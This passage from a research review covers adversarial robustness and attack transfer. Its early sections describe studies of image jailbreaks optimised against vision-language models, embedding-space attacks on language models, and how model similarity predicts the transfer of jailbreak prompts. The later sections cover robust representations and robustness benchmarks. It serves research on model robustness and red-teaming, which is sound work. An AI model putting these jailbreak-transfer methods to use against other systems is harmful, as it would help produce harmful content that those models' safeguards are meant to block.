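Transfer can also fail almost completely between models with very similar architectures. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about images. Each has a vision backbone that turns an image into vectors, a language model, and a connector that converts the vectors into a form the language model can use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse.

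Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 of these models. They optimised images against 30 of them individually and against three groups of eight. Every image worked on the models used to make it. The individual attacks succeeded within 500 steps, and attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. But the images, including those made against groups, had little or no effect on any other model. This was true even when the models shared a vision backbone or a language model.

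Attacks partly transferred between models that started from identical weights. In a test of four such models, three had extra training data. An image made on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image also lost much of its effect when the model it was made for continued to train. After two more epochs, the score fell from about 87.5% to 40%, close to the 30% the model scored without an attack. Nothing transferred to a target whose connector had been trained separately before the whole model was trained, even from a model with the same starting weights.

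Attacks transferred well only when the researchers made them on eight models nearly identical to the target. Even these attacks failed on the model with the separately trained connector.

These results suggest that failed transfer is not good evidence of an architectural difference. The language models were all transformers, and some pairs differed only in the length or order of their training. Every model the researchers attacked directly was easy to jailbreak, so resistance to transferred images did not indicate general robustness.

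Schaeffer and colleagues say that transferable attacks may exist and that a different optimisation method might have found them. They suggest that their images may have overfitted to the models used to make them because there were so many possible images to choose from. A 512 by 512 pixel image has roughly 10^1,900,000 possible versions, while a typical optimised text attack chooses from around 10^100 possible strings. But attacks on image classifiers choose from a similarly large number of images and often transfer, so this can't be the whole explanation.

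### Input space and representation space

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it acts. A data-space attack changes the input, which has the same form for every model. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside a model, and different models can encode the same information in different ways.

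Their argument starts with a simple network that computes a representation φ(x) of an input x and multiplies it by output weights w:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

A second network has a transformed representation, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output weights are Qᵀw, which exactly cancel the transformation:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, both outputs change by the same amount, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly.

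Suppose the attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w·δ, but the second's changes by w·Qδ. The two changes are equal for every δ only if Q leaves w unchanged. For example, the first network might store its evidence for "cat" in the first of two coordinates, while the second network stores it in the other. Changing the first coordinate would then change the first network's output but not the second's.

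Gupta and colleagues then calculate how much of the damage transfers if Q is a random rotation. The strongest attack of a given length points along w, so the fraction that transfers is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Half the time this fraction is negative, which means the attack moves the second network's output in the opposite direction. The fraction averages zero, and with H dimensions its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 512, that is 3.5%, and the chance that the fraction exceeds 20% in either direction is less than one in 10,000.

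The proof explains why representation-space attacks can fail between models that behave identically. It assumes that both networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why data-space attacks transfer between different architectures. Two real networks can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs and still respond differently to adversarial ones, and transfer experiments test whether they do.

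To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They applied the perturbation either to the pixels or to the output of one of the network's layers, and optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks at a time.

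Pixel attacks worked about as well, or only slightly less well, on networks that were not used to make them. Attacks on internal layers worked on the networks used to make them but rarely on others. Attacks on the earliest layer tested did sometimes transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much. Making the perturbations larger or optimising them against more networks did not improve transfer.

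This is good evidence that changing where an attack is applied can prevent transfer even when the architecture stays the same, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest limit was about eight times the usual 8/255. A pattern that strong may contain visible features of the chosen class, which any competent classifier would recognise. The ten networks also shared an architecture, so the experiment can't show whether pixel attacks would transfer equally well from a ResNet to a transformer.

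Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Attacks on the vectors a language model receives in place of words mostly failed on independently developed models, but they transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The attacks had the same number of adjustable values in both cases, so greater freedom to overfit can't explain why some failed to transfer.

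They apply the same reasoning to the failed image jailbreaks. They argue that, for a model whose main component processes text, an image acts like a change to the model's internal vectors, because the connector translates the image in a way specific to that model. Their comparison supports this, as no two models they compared had similar image representations just after the connector. When they bypassed the connector and optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attacks transferred. Text attacks also transferred between vision-language models, with success rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

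Calling an image a representation-space input is an interpretation made after the failures were known. The complete model takes an image as an ordinary input, as a classifier does. The bypass experiment makes the connector a likely cause, but Gupta and colleagues note that they studied only models with a separate connector, not models that process images and text together from the start.

### Similarity between language models

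If attacks transfer because models represent inputs in similar ways, measuring that similarity should help predict transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open-weight language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. These form 380 ordered pairs of source and target models.

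To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models score highly if they agree on these neighbours:

similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either)

Rotating a model's representation would not change this score, because the same prompts would remain close together. The score is therefore a sensible measure for text attacks, which act on the input the models share, but the representation-space attacks depended on whether the models' coordinates were aligned.

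The researchers then ran a standard set of 10,329 adversarial prompts on every model, collecting ten responses to each. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful they were. An attack's strength was its average score on the source model, and it counted as a success if its highest score on the target model was at least 0.5. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1, so a single response could easily have given the wrong result.

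For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC, while less similar pairs varied widely, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for predictable transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 were that large. The 380 ordered pairs also amount to only 190 distinct comparisons, 15 of them among the large models, because the researchers averaged the two directions of transfer and similarity is the same in both.

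The researchers also tried to increase transfer by making models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless questions, without using any of the target's answers to harmful ones. In one experiment, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, attacks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target. This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity increases transfer, although imitation could have changed the source in other relevant ways. Training a source to imitate a third model would have been a useful control.

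All 20 models were decoder-only transformers, so the study explains some of the variation in how well attacks transfer within one architecture. It can't show whether attacks would also transfer between a transformer and a state space model with equally similar representations.

### Common causes and equal robustness

Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is good evidence that some of their weaknesses have a common cause. More than 40% of the examples made with the best attack on a transformer also fooled convolutional networks that weren't used to make them. Non-robust features in shared training data could explain this, as could similar representations learned for other reasons. Transfer rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because most of the models were trained on the same photographs. Architecture also may not be the reason some examples fail to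 transfer, since pre-training, image size, connectors and the choice of attack can all reduce transfer even when the architecture stays the same.

Two models can be equally vulnerable to direct attacks even when attacks made on one rarely fool the other. Mahmood and colleagues' ViT-L and BiT-50 both had a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 under the two strongest direct attacks, yet only 5.7% of the attacks made on BiT-50 fooled ViT-L. ViT-L would have appeared about 94% robust if it had been tested only with those transferred attacks.

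Two models can also share many weaknesses but differ in robustness. In *Defense That Attacks*, attacks made at 16/255 on the smaller of two adversarially trained ViTs reduced the larger one to 6.9% accuracy, the strongest average transfer in the study's comparison of model families. When attacked directly at 2/255, the perturbation limit used in their training, the smaller model kept 26.0% accuracy and the larger one kept 36.4%.

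## Whether robust models of different architectures work alike

When an attack transfers, two models share a weakness, but they may still solve the task in different ways. Researchers test this by comparing what the models compute from the same inputs. Much of this work tests the universality hypothesis, the idea that all neural networks trained for the same task end up highly similar.

The hypothesis that different networks learn the same representations is probably wrong in its strict form, because networks with nearly equal accuracy often give different answers to the same input. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) proposes the narrower hypothesis that robust networks tend towards the same representations whatever their architecture. An ordinary classifier can use any pattern that predicts the label, so different networks may settle on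 different patterns. Robust training rules out patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, which leaves fewer solutions. If very few remain, findings about a robust convolutional network should mostly hold for a robust transformer too.

### How to compare two networks

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer. It depends heavily on accuracy. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, their agreement can be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

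Other measures compare representations, usually the numbers in the layer just before the final one, which turns them into class scores. Researchers run the same images through both networks and record the results in two matrices, R and R′, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, they can compute linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

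‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of R′ᵀR measures how closely a neuron in one network rises and falls with a neuron in the other across the images. The numerator sums the squares of these entries, and the denominator uses similar sums within each network to keep the score between 0 and 1. If each network had only one neuron, CKA would be the square of the two neurons' correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 would give 0.64. Rotating a representation doesn't change CKA, but it is enough to stop an attack on one network's internal vectors from working on another's.

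CKA can be high even when two networks use different features. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of a neuron in one network that detects cats' ears and a neuron in another that detects their tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two neurons tend to activate together.

Image inversion is meant to separate such features. It starts from a seed image s of a different class, say a toucan, and changes the pixels until the network represents it almost as it represents a target image x of a cat:

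minimise over s: ‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the network's representation. A network that recognises cats by their tails should produce a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear-detecting network would find nothing catlike in that picture, so CKA measured on a set of such pictures would be low.

In practice, inversion gives recognisable features only for robust networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, show that an ordinary network's inverted images look almost exactly like the seed. Such an image is in effect an adversarial example aimed at the network's representation. Low similarity on these images may therefore partly repeat the finding that attacks often fail to transfer between ordinary models, and higher similarity between robust networks may repeat the finding in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks transfer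 better between adversarially trained ones. The two lines of evidence are not independent. (*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) goes further and uses transfer itself to measure similarity, across 69 architectures.)

### Convergence among convolutional networks

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. The average similarity between them, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted images. As a network became more robust, it became more similar to networks of every other architecture. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the robust networks were convolutional, so the evidence doesn't show that this happens regardless of architecture.

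Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They applied it to two ResNets and two VGGs, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. The ResNets were similar mainly to each other after ordinary training, but adversarial training made the different designs highly similar too.

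Klabunde and colleagues repeated the test with four similarity measures and three datasets. They used seven convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (four ResNets of various widths and depths, a ResNeXt, a DenseNet and a VGG) and four on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They compared versions trained against ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size.

On ImageNet, representations became more similar as robustness increased, on every measure used. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only a measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbours was significantly correlated with robustness. Similarity was already high on ImageNet100, which may have left less room for it to rise. The most robust versions of the CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 57% to 86% accuracy on unaltered images, so uneven training could have kept their representations from becoming more similar. For inverted images, similarity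 rose with robustness on all three datasets.

On ordinary images, average agreement between networks fell as robustness rose. If robust networks were close to a single solution, they should also give the same answers. But part of the fall is a side effect of lower accuracy. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it were right on 75.8% and 77.0% of ImageNet photographs, so they had to agree on at least 53%. Their most robust versions were right on 62.8% and 66.9%, so they had to agree on at least 30%. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement rose relative to the possible range. The better evidence against universality is that robust networks agreed far less often than their accuracies allowed.

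The disagreements seem to arise in the last layer. On ImageNet, the most robust networks represented the images they disagreed about roughly as similarly as those they agreed about, and slightly more similarly by three of the four measures. Klabunde and colleagues then replaced each network's last layer with a new one trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs for 30 epochs. With the new layers, the robust networks agreed more often than either they or the ordinary networks had with their original last layers, except in pairs that included ResNet-18. This suggests that similar representations make similar answers possible, but that robust training alone doesn't produce them. But the new layers were less accurate and less robust than the originals.

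### Robust networks, monkeys and people

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used a measure that falls between comparing networks' representations and comparing their answers. For two categories, such as cars and faces, they found the direction in each network's representation that best separates them. They scored each image by its position along that direction, then correlated the scores from two networks. A high correlation means that the same images tend to be clear-cut or borderline for both networks, even if both classify every image correctly.

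Nine adversarially trained networks with different architectures had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another. Their correlation with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex was only 0.27, compared with 0.57 between two monkeys. Forty-three networks with ordinary training averaged 0.29 with the monkeys, so adversarial training made networks more like each other but no more like monkeys. The robust networks had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which may explain some of their similarity.

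A test on harder images found much less agreement among robust models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each pair of models, the researchers chose two classes, such as lion and race car. A search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one model confidently classified the image as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such images, 168 for each of the six pairs of models, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

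| | Agreement with a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The figures for each model cover only the images made so that it and another model would disagree. One of the two models always chose lion and the other race car, so exactly one matched the participant, and the average had to be about 50%. An individual model could still have scored much higher, but none of the four stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a model that judged the images as people do scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

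These results count against the idea that robust training leads to a single solution. The search found images on which models disagreed, whether it compared the two convolutional networks, the two transformers, or one of each. Models can disagree on these images and still have high robust accuracy, because the images are not small perturbations of photographs.

The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time and with one another 67.2% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The researchers chose the images to make robust models disagree, so the models probably agree more often on ordinary photographs.

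On images designed to make other models disagree, the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L matched people better than the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L did, according to a measure that takes confidence into account. But the study used one trained copy of each model, and the training recipes weren't identical, so the researchers do not attribute the difference to architecture.

### Harmful cues in ordinary photographs

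Robust models can also help identify the mistakes that non-robust features cause. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary model gets wrong and a robust version of the same architecture gets right. They call these images jammed because they hypothesize that a non-robust cue misled the ordinary model. They tested three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, with several robust versions of each convolutional network.

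Jammed images made up 3.1% to 5.3% of the photographs in every comparison, but different architectures were jammed by mostly different images. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of images in both sets by the number in either. The overlap between architectures was typically below 0.15, and it could be even lower between a convolutional network and a transformer. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.15 means that about a quarter of each set's images are shared. Two unrelated sets, each containing 4% of the photographs, would share only about 4% of their images, so an overlap near 0.15 would still be well above chance.

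It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from architecture. Within one architecture, changing only the strength of the robust model's training gave an overlap of 0.40 to 0.47, but both sets used the same ordinary model, which raises the overlap. The comparison lacks a second ordinary model of the same architecture, trained from a different random start. Membership of the set is also unstable, since cropping 2% from the edges of the photographs removed 738 of ResNet-50's 2,140 jammed images and added 873 new ones.

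These errors may not all come from a harmful cue, either. Removing fine detail corrected ResNet-50's answer on 31.8% of its jammed images. But when Zhang and colleagues added the fine detail from a jammed image to another photograph, the wrong label carried over only 0.17% of the time, so the detail rarely misleads the model outside its original image. Some of the remaining errors may be near-ties between labels that any small change could reverse.

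### Perturbations inside language models

Most internal comparisons of language models concern how a change to the text spreads through the layers. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, applied six kinds of random change to 300 Wikipedia passages. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, all transformers.

The table shows results for changes affecting 30% of the text. Output change measures the difference between the text the smallest GPT-2 generated before and after the changes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Prediction error is the same model's average negative log-probability per token, which was 3.92 on unaltered text. The last column subtracts Qwen2.5's average rise in error from GPT-2's, so a negative figure means GPT-2's error rose less on average.

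| | Output change | Prediction error | GPT-2's rise minus Qwen2.5's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 | −0.70 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 | −0.52 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 | −0.86 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 | −0.14 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 | −0.04 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 | +0.30 |

Random characters changed the output most, but random tokens raised the prediction error most. Random characters and typos also gave the lowest CKA between GPT-2's representations of the original and altered text, while shuffling, a common test of whether models depend on word order, left CKA fairly high. Part of that difference is an artefact, because CKA compares the two versions position by position. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens, which shifts every later token to a new position, while shuffling keeps the number of tokens the same.

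The profiles are only partly consistent across models. GPT-2's error rose less than Qwen2.5's under five of the perturbations and more under shuffling. This apparent interaction between model and perturbation can't be clearly attributed to architecture, because both model families are transformers and they also differ in training data, size and tokenization. Chan and colleagues did not test whether the differences in error were statistically significant.

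In all six models, prediction error was higher when Chan and colleagues used gradients to choose the replacement tokens than when they used random replacements at the same positions. At a replacement rate of 30%, the error for the smallest GPT-2 was 11.03 with gradient-chosen tokens and 8.52 with random ones. For the smaller Qwen2.5, it was 10.09 and 8.87.

*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer split between transformers. The researchers gave five language models text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise, and measured how far each layer's representation moved. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2, the representations moved a lot in the early layers, and later layers removed between 21% and 60% of the shift. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the shift was small in the early layers and grew with depth, and for most kinds of noise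 the later layers removed almost none of it.

### Similar representations and common causes

A model's internal representations can shift a lot without causing it to fail. Under three other kinds of typing error, Llama-3's final-layer representation shifted about four to five times as far as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of its previously correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%. Labiosa and colleagues also replaced one layer's representation of the noisy text with its representation of the clean text, to see where this restored the right answer. In the two models where this method was most reliable, it tended to work best at the layers whose representations had shifted least.

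Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, report that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy under attack and on internal stability. They trained 45 small fully connected networks on MNIST against three single-step attacks. The networks that lost the least accuracy under their own attack had the least stable representations. But that attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the fast gradient sign method. When both groups were tested against the fast gradient sign method at its largest size, the networks trained against it had higher accuracy and more stable representations than those trained against the weaker attack. Most of the apparent conflict therefore seems to come from testing the defences with attacks of different strengths.

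Robustness can also improve with little internal change. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that further training on corrupted images made a vision transformer more robust, but the features it extracted from a corrupted image stayed about as similar to those from the clean image as before. Models not trained for robustness can also have similar representations. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found dimensions shared across architectures, training objectives and datasets in such models.

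Similar representations therefore make it more plausible that two networks fail for the same reason, but they can't prove it. The networks may have similar representations because they learned from the same photographs, while their errors arise in their last layers, which differ. Low similarity doesn't rule out a common cause either, just as a low overlap in errors doesn't.

A more direct test would be to filter the suspected cause, fine detail, out of both models' jammed images. Zhang and colleagues did this for ResNet-50. If the same filter corrected a similar share of a vision transformer's jammed images, and far fewer of either model's other errors, fine detail would be a good candidate for a common cause, even though the two models fail on different photographs.

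## Large surveys across models and perturbations

Surveys test dozens or hundreds of models against many perturbations, while internal comparisons cover a handful of networks at a time. If robustness is one property, a model that scores high on one perturbation should usually score high on the others.

Columns can also rise and fall together for a less interesting reason. A model that recognises few ordinary photographs will recognise few foggy ones and few attacked ones. Two scores that both depend on ordinary accuracy will therefore be correlated even if nothing else connects them. Partial correlation removes this effect. If a and b are the scores under two perturbations, c is ordinary accuracy and r is the correlation between each pair, then the correlation between a and b with accuracy held fixed is

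(r_ab − r_ac·r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²))

A raw correlation of 0.80 between two kinds of robustness may or may not be explained by ordinary accuracy. To illustrate with invented figures, if each kind has a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy, the partial correlation controlling for accuracy is −0.05, so accuracy explains the whole relationship. If each has a correlation of only 0.60 with accuracy, the partial correlation is 0.69.

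Correcting for accuracy can also remove too much. If extra training data improves both accuracy and robustness, the correction subtracts part of the data's effect on robustness.

### Natural shifts in 39 convolutional networks

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, corrected for ImageNet accuracy when comparing 39 image models on 23 measures of robustness. The tests included corrupted images, objects photographed in unusual poses, and video frames. For each measure, they fitted a line that predicted a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy and kept only the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted scores.

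They then ran a principal component analysis on the residuals. This method finds the weighted combination of measures on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. To see how large a component chance would produce, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times on shuffled data. Each shuffle reassigned every measure's values among the models at random, which breaks any correlation between measures. Only the first component explained more of the variation than it did in the shuffled data.

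Djolonga and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that robustness has a single main dimension beyond accuracy, but only for natural shifts. They tested no adversarial attacks, and all 39 of their models were convolutional.

The test could also have missed smaller dimensions. The components' shares of the variation add up to 100%, so a large first component leaves less for the second. The second is then compared with a threshold set by shuffled data, which has no large component. Some of the measures overlap. For example, two video collections each supplied two measures based on the same frames, and this alone would make each pair's residuals similar.

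The common dimension may largely reflect the scale of training. Thirteen of the models came from one project, BiT, and had similar designs but different sizes and amounts of pre-training data. In a separate experiment, Djolonga and colleagues pre-trained a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as many steps. Its error rate fell by 20% to 30% on most of the shifted test sets. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network reduced errors by 5% to 20%. Increasing scale improved performance on shifted images much more than on ordinary ImageNet images, which would produce a shared residual.

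### Training against 32 attacks

Robustness looks less like a single property under adversarial attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, studied five types of attack on ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Three types limited the size of the change to the image, as measured by the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. A fourth changed the numbers that JPEG compression uses to represent an image, and the fifth, elastic deformation, shifted pixels smoothly, as if stretching a rubber sheet. Each type came in six or seven strengths, making 32 attacks in total. The researchers trained networks against each type at a range of strengths and tested every network against every attack.

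Training against elastic deformations with a limit of four or more pixels generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of the same strength but lowered it against all the other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such a conflict can be unavoidable on an artificial task, and here it appeared on photographs. Strong adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which may explain part of the drop against other attacks.

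The conflict depended on which perturbations the networks were trained against. Training on ℓ2 perturbations gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training did, but higher accuracy against every other type of attack. Architecture can't explain these differences, because all the networks were ResNet-50s.

Kang and colleagues also show that the choice of attack strengths can make robustness seem to transfer better or worse than it does. When they deliberately kept only some of the strengths, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked more powerful than in the full results. They doubt that even 100 steps were enough to find the worst elastic deformation, so the networks' true accuracy against that attack may be lower than reported.

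### A survey of 706 robust models

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for the same patterns in a much larger group of models. They collected 187 published models and trained 519 more, mostly against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images. They measured each model's robust accuracy under the attack it had been trained against, then measured it again after changing either the images or the attack. They ran about 60,700 evaluations.

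R² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. When the attack stayed the same but the photographs changed, R² was above 0.9 for most of the new image sets. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 18 points on average, but the order of the models stayed much the same, so a ranking can be stable even when robustness generalises poorly.

How well robustness to one attack predicted robustness to another depended on the type of attack. For larger ℓ perturbations, or ones with a different ℓ limit, R² was above 0.7 in every comparison, a correlation of at least 0.84. Robustness to an attack that shifts an image's colours was also fairly predictable. But among CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ∞ robustness was almost no help in predicting robustness to StAdv, which bends the image, or to LPA, which limits how different the altered image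 looks as measured by a neural network. R² was close to zero for both.

Ordinary accuracy probably doesn't explain the correlations among ℓ attacks. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy on unaltered images and its robust accuracy on shifted ones. The correlations are good evidence that robustness to ℓ perturbations has a common dimension, but that dimension does not extend to every attack.

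To find models that depart from the trend, they calculated

R′(f) = R_new(f) − β(R_old(f))

where R_old is model f's robust accuracy under familiar conditions, R_new is its robust accuracy under new ones, and β is the fitted line. A positive R′ means that the model does better than its familiar score predicts. This is the method Djolonga and colleagues used, with robust accuracy in place of ordinary accuracy.

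One CIFAR-10 model trained with a method called HE ranked 70th under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, with 53.8% robust accuracy compared with 70.7% for the top model. Averaged over six unfamiliar attacks, however, the HE model scored 46.2% and the top model 35.8%. Both are wide residual networks, so the reversal probably comes from training rather than the type of architecture. Testing the HE model with an adaptive attack would be worthwhile.

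Architecture also had some effect, with ViT further above the trend than any other architecture in the comparison. Larger models were more robust to both new photographs and new attacks, but they fell further below the trend when the attack changed, because size helped much more against the familiar attack than the new one. Extra training data improved robustness to both kinds of change.

If the trend continued, a CIFAR-10 model with perfect robust accuracy under its ℓ∞ training attack would average only about 52% under the six unfamiliar attacks. This extrapolates far beyond any existing model, but it suggests that better ℓ∞ training alone won't produce general robustness.

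### Forty backbones and five test conditions

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) calculated separate correlations for convolutional, attention-based and hybrid models. It fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks, or backbones, on six small image datasets, which included flowers, aircraft and satellite photographs. Each dataset had about 1,000 to 7,000 training images.

All the fine-tuning used ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Half of it used standard adversarial training, and the other half used TRADES, which trains a model to classify unaltered images correctly and to give similar outputs for their perturbed versions. Fine-tuning followed one of three schedules: 50 epochs for the whole network, five epochs for the whole network, or 50 epochs for a new final layer alone. Together these choices gave 1,440 models. The researchers tested each one on unaltered images, on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks,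 and on common corruptions such as blur and snow, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

To measure whether robustness was uniform, they ranked the models under each of the five conditions and calculated the rank correlation ρ for each of the ten pairs of conditions. They then averaged the sizes of these correlations, ignoring their signs:

mean absolute correlation = (1/10) Σ|ρⱼₖ|

The result averaged 0.795 across the six image datasets. This figure covers only the models fully fine-tuned for 50 epochs, which account for 2,400 of the 7,200 measurements. The table also gives the figure for each type of architecture and the best overall rank any model of that type achieved.

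| | Backbones | Mean absolute correlation | Best rank out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 5 | 0.871 | 2 |
| Attention | 18 | 0.816 | 6 |
| Convolutional | 17 | 0.740 | 1 |

There are several reasons to doubt the initial impression that robustness is most like a single property in hybrids and least like one in convolutional networks.

The measure ignores the sign of each correlation. If robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had a correlation of +0.8 in one group of models and −0.8 in another, both groups would get the same score, even though models in the second group that resisted one attack well would tend to resist the other poorly. Kang and colleagues found such conflicts with elastic training. Most of the correlations here are probably positive, but we can't confirm that from the average alone.

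The figure also partly reflects ordinary accuracy. One of the five "perturbation types" is unaltered images, so four of the ten correlations compare ordinary accuracy with accuracy on altered images, and the researchers did not correct the other six for ordinary accuracy. The models' accuracy, averaged over all collections and conditions, ranged from 9% to 66%. A model that barely learned the task will score badly under every condition, which by itself produces high correlations.

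The hybrid figure comes from ten models, made by training five backbones with two methods each. Two of the backbones are the same network with different pre-training. A sixth backbone, EdgeNeXt, is listed as convolutional in some of the paper's tables and as hybrid in others. With ten models, a single correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.97, which includes the convolutional figure. Averaging over pairs of conditions and image collections narrows the interval, but every correlation uses the same ten models. Although the hybrids had the highest figure on five of the six collections, none of them had adversarial pre-training. The models that had it scored only 0.714 as a group, so some of the gap between hybrid and convolutional models could come from pre-training.

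Convolutional models had the lowest mean absolute correlation but the best robustness scores, so a high correlation does not imply high robustness. ConvNeXt-B, pre-trained with labels on a 22,000-class version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with TRADES, ranked first overall. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid, came second and third, and the best attention-based models, EVA-02-B and Swin-B, came sixth and eighth. A convolutional network also ranked first on each of the six collections. Among the smallest models, the hybrid CoaT did best, ranking 18th overall.

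This ranking comes from a Borda count, in which a model earns a point for each model it beats on each combination of image collection and condition. ConvNeXt-B earned 2,281 of a possible 2,370 points, so it placed about fourth out of 80 on average. A model can therefore be among the best under nearly every condition tested, although those conditions include unaltered images.

Pre-training changed the ranking as much as architecture did. With TRADES, ViT-B ranked from 22nd to 79th depending on how it had been pre-trained. The ranking also depended on the fine-tuning schedule. After five epochs, adversarially pre-trained convolutional networks took the top four places, while the ConvNeXt-B that had ranked first after 50 epochs was 57th, though sixth by total accuracy. When only the final layer was trained, DeiT-S, an adversarially pre-trained transformer, took the top two places.

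The scores may also overstate robustness. The evaluation seems to have rotated through AutoAttack's four attacks, using only one on each image. That would give average accuracy over the four attacks, not accuracy against the worst of them. The results apply only to models with 5 to 90 million parameters, fine-tuned on little data. Each configuration had the same computing budget for choosing its settings, so slower models got fewer trials.

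### Rankings that reverse

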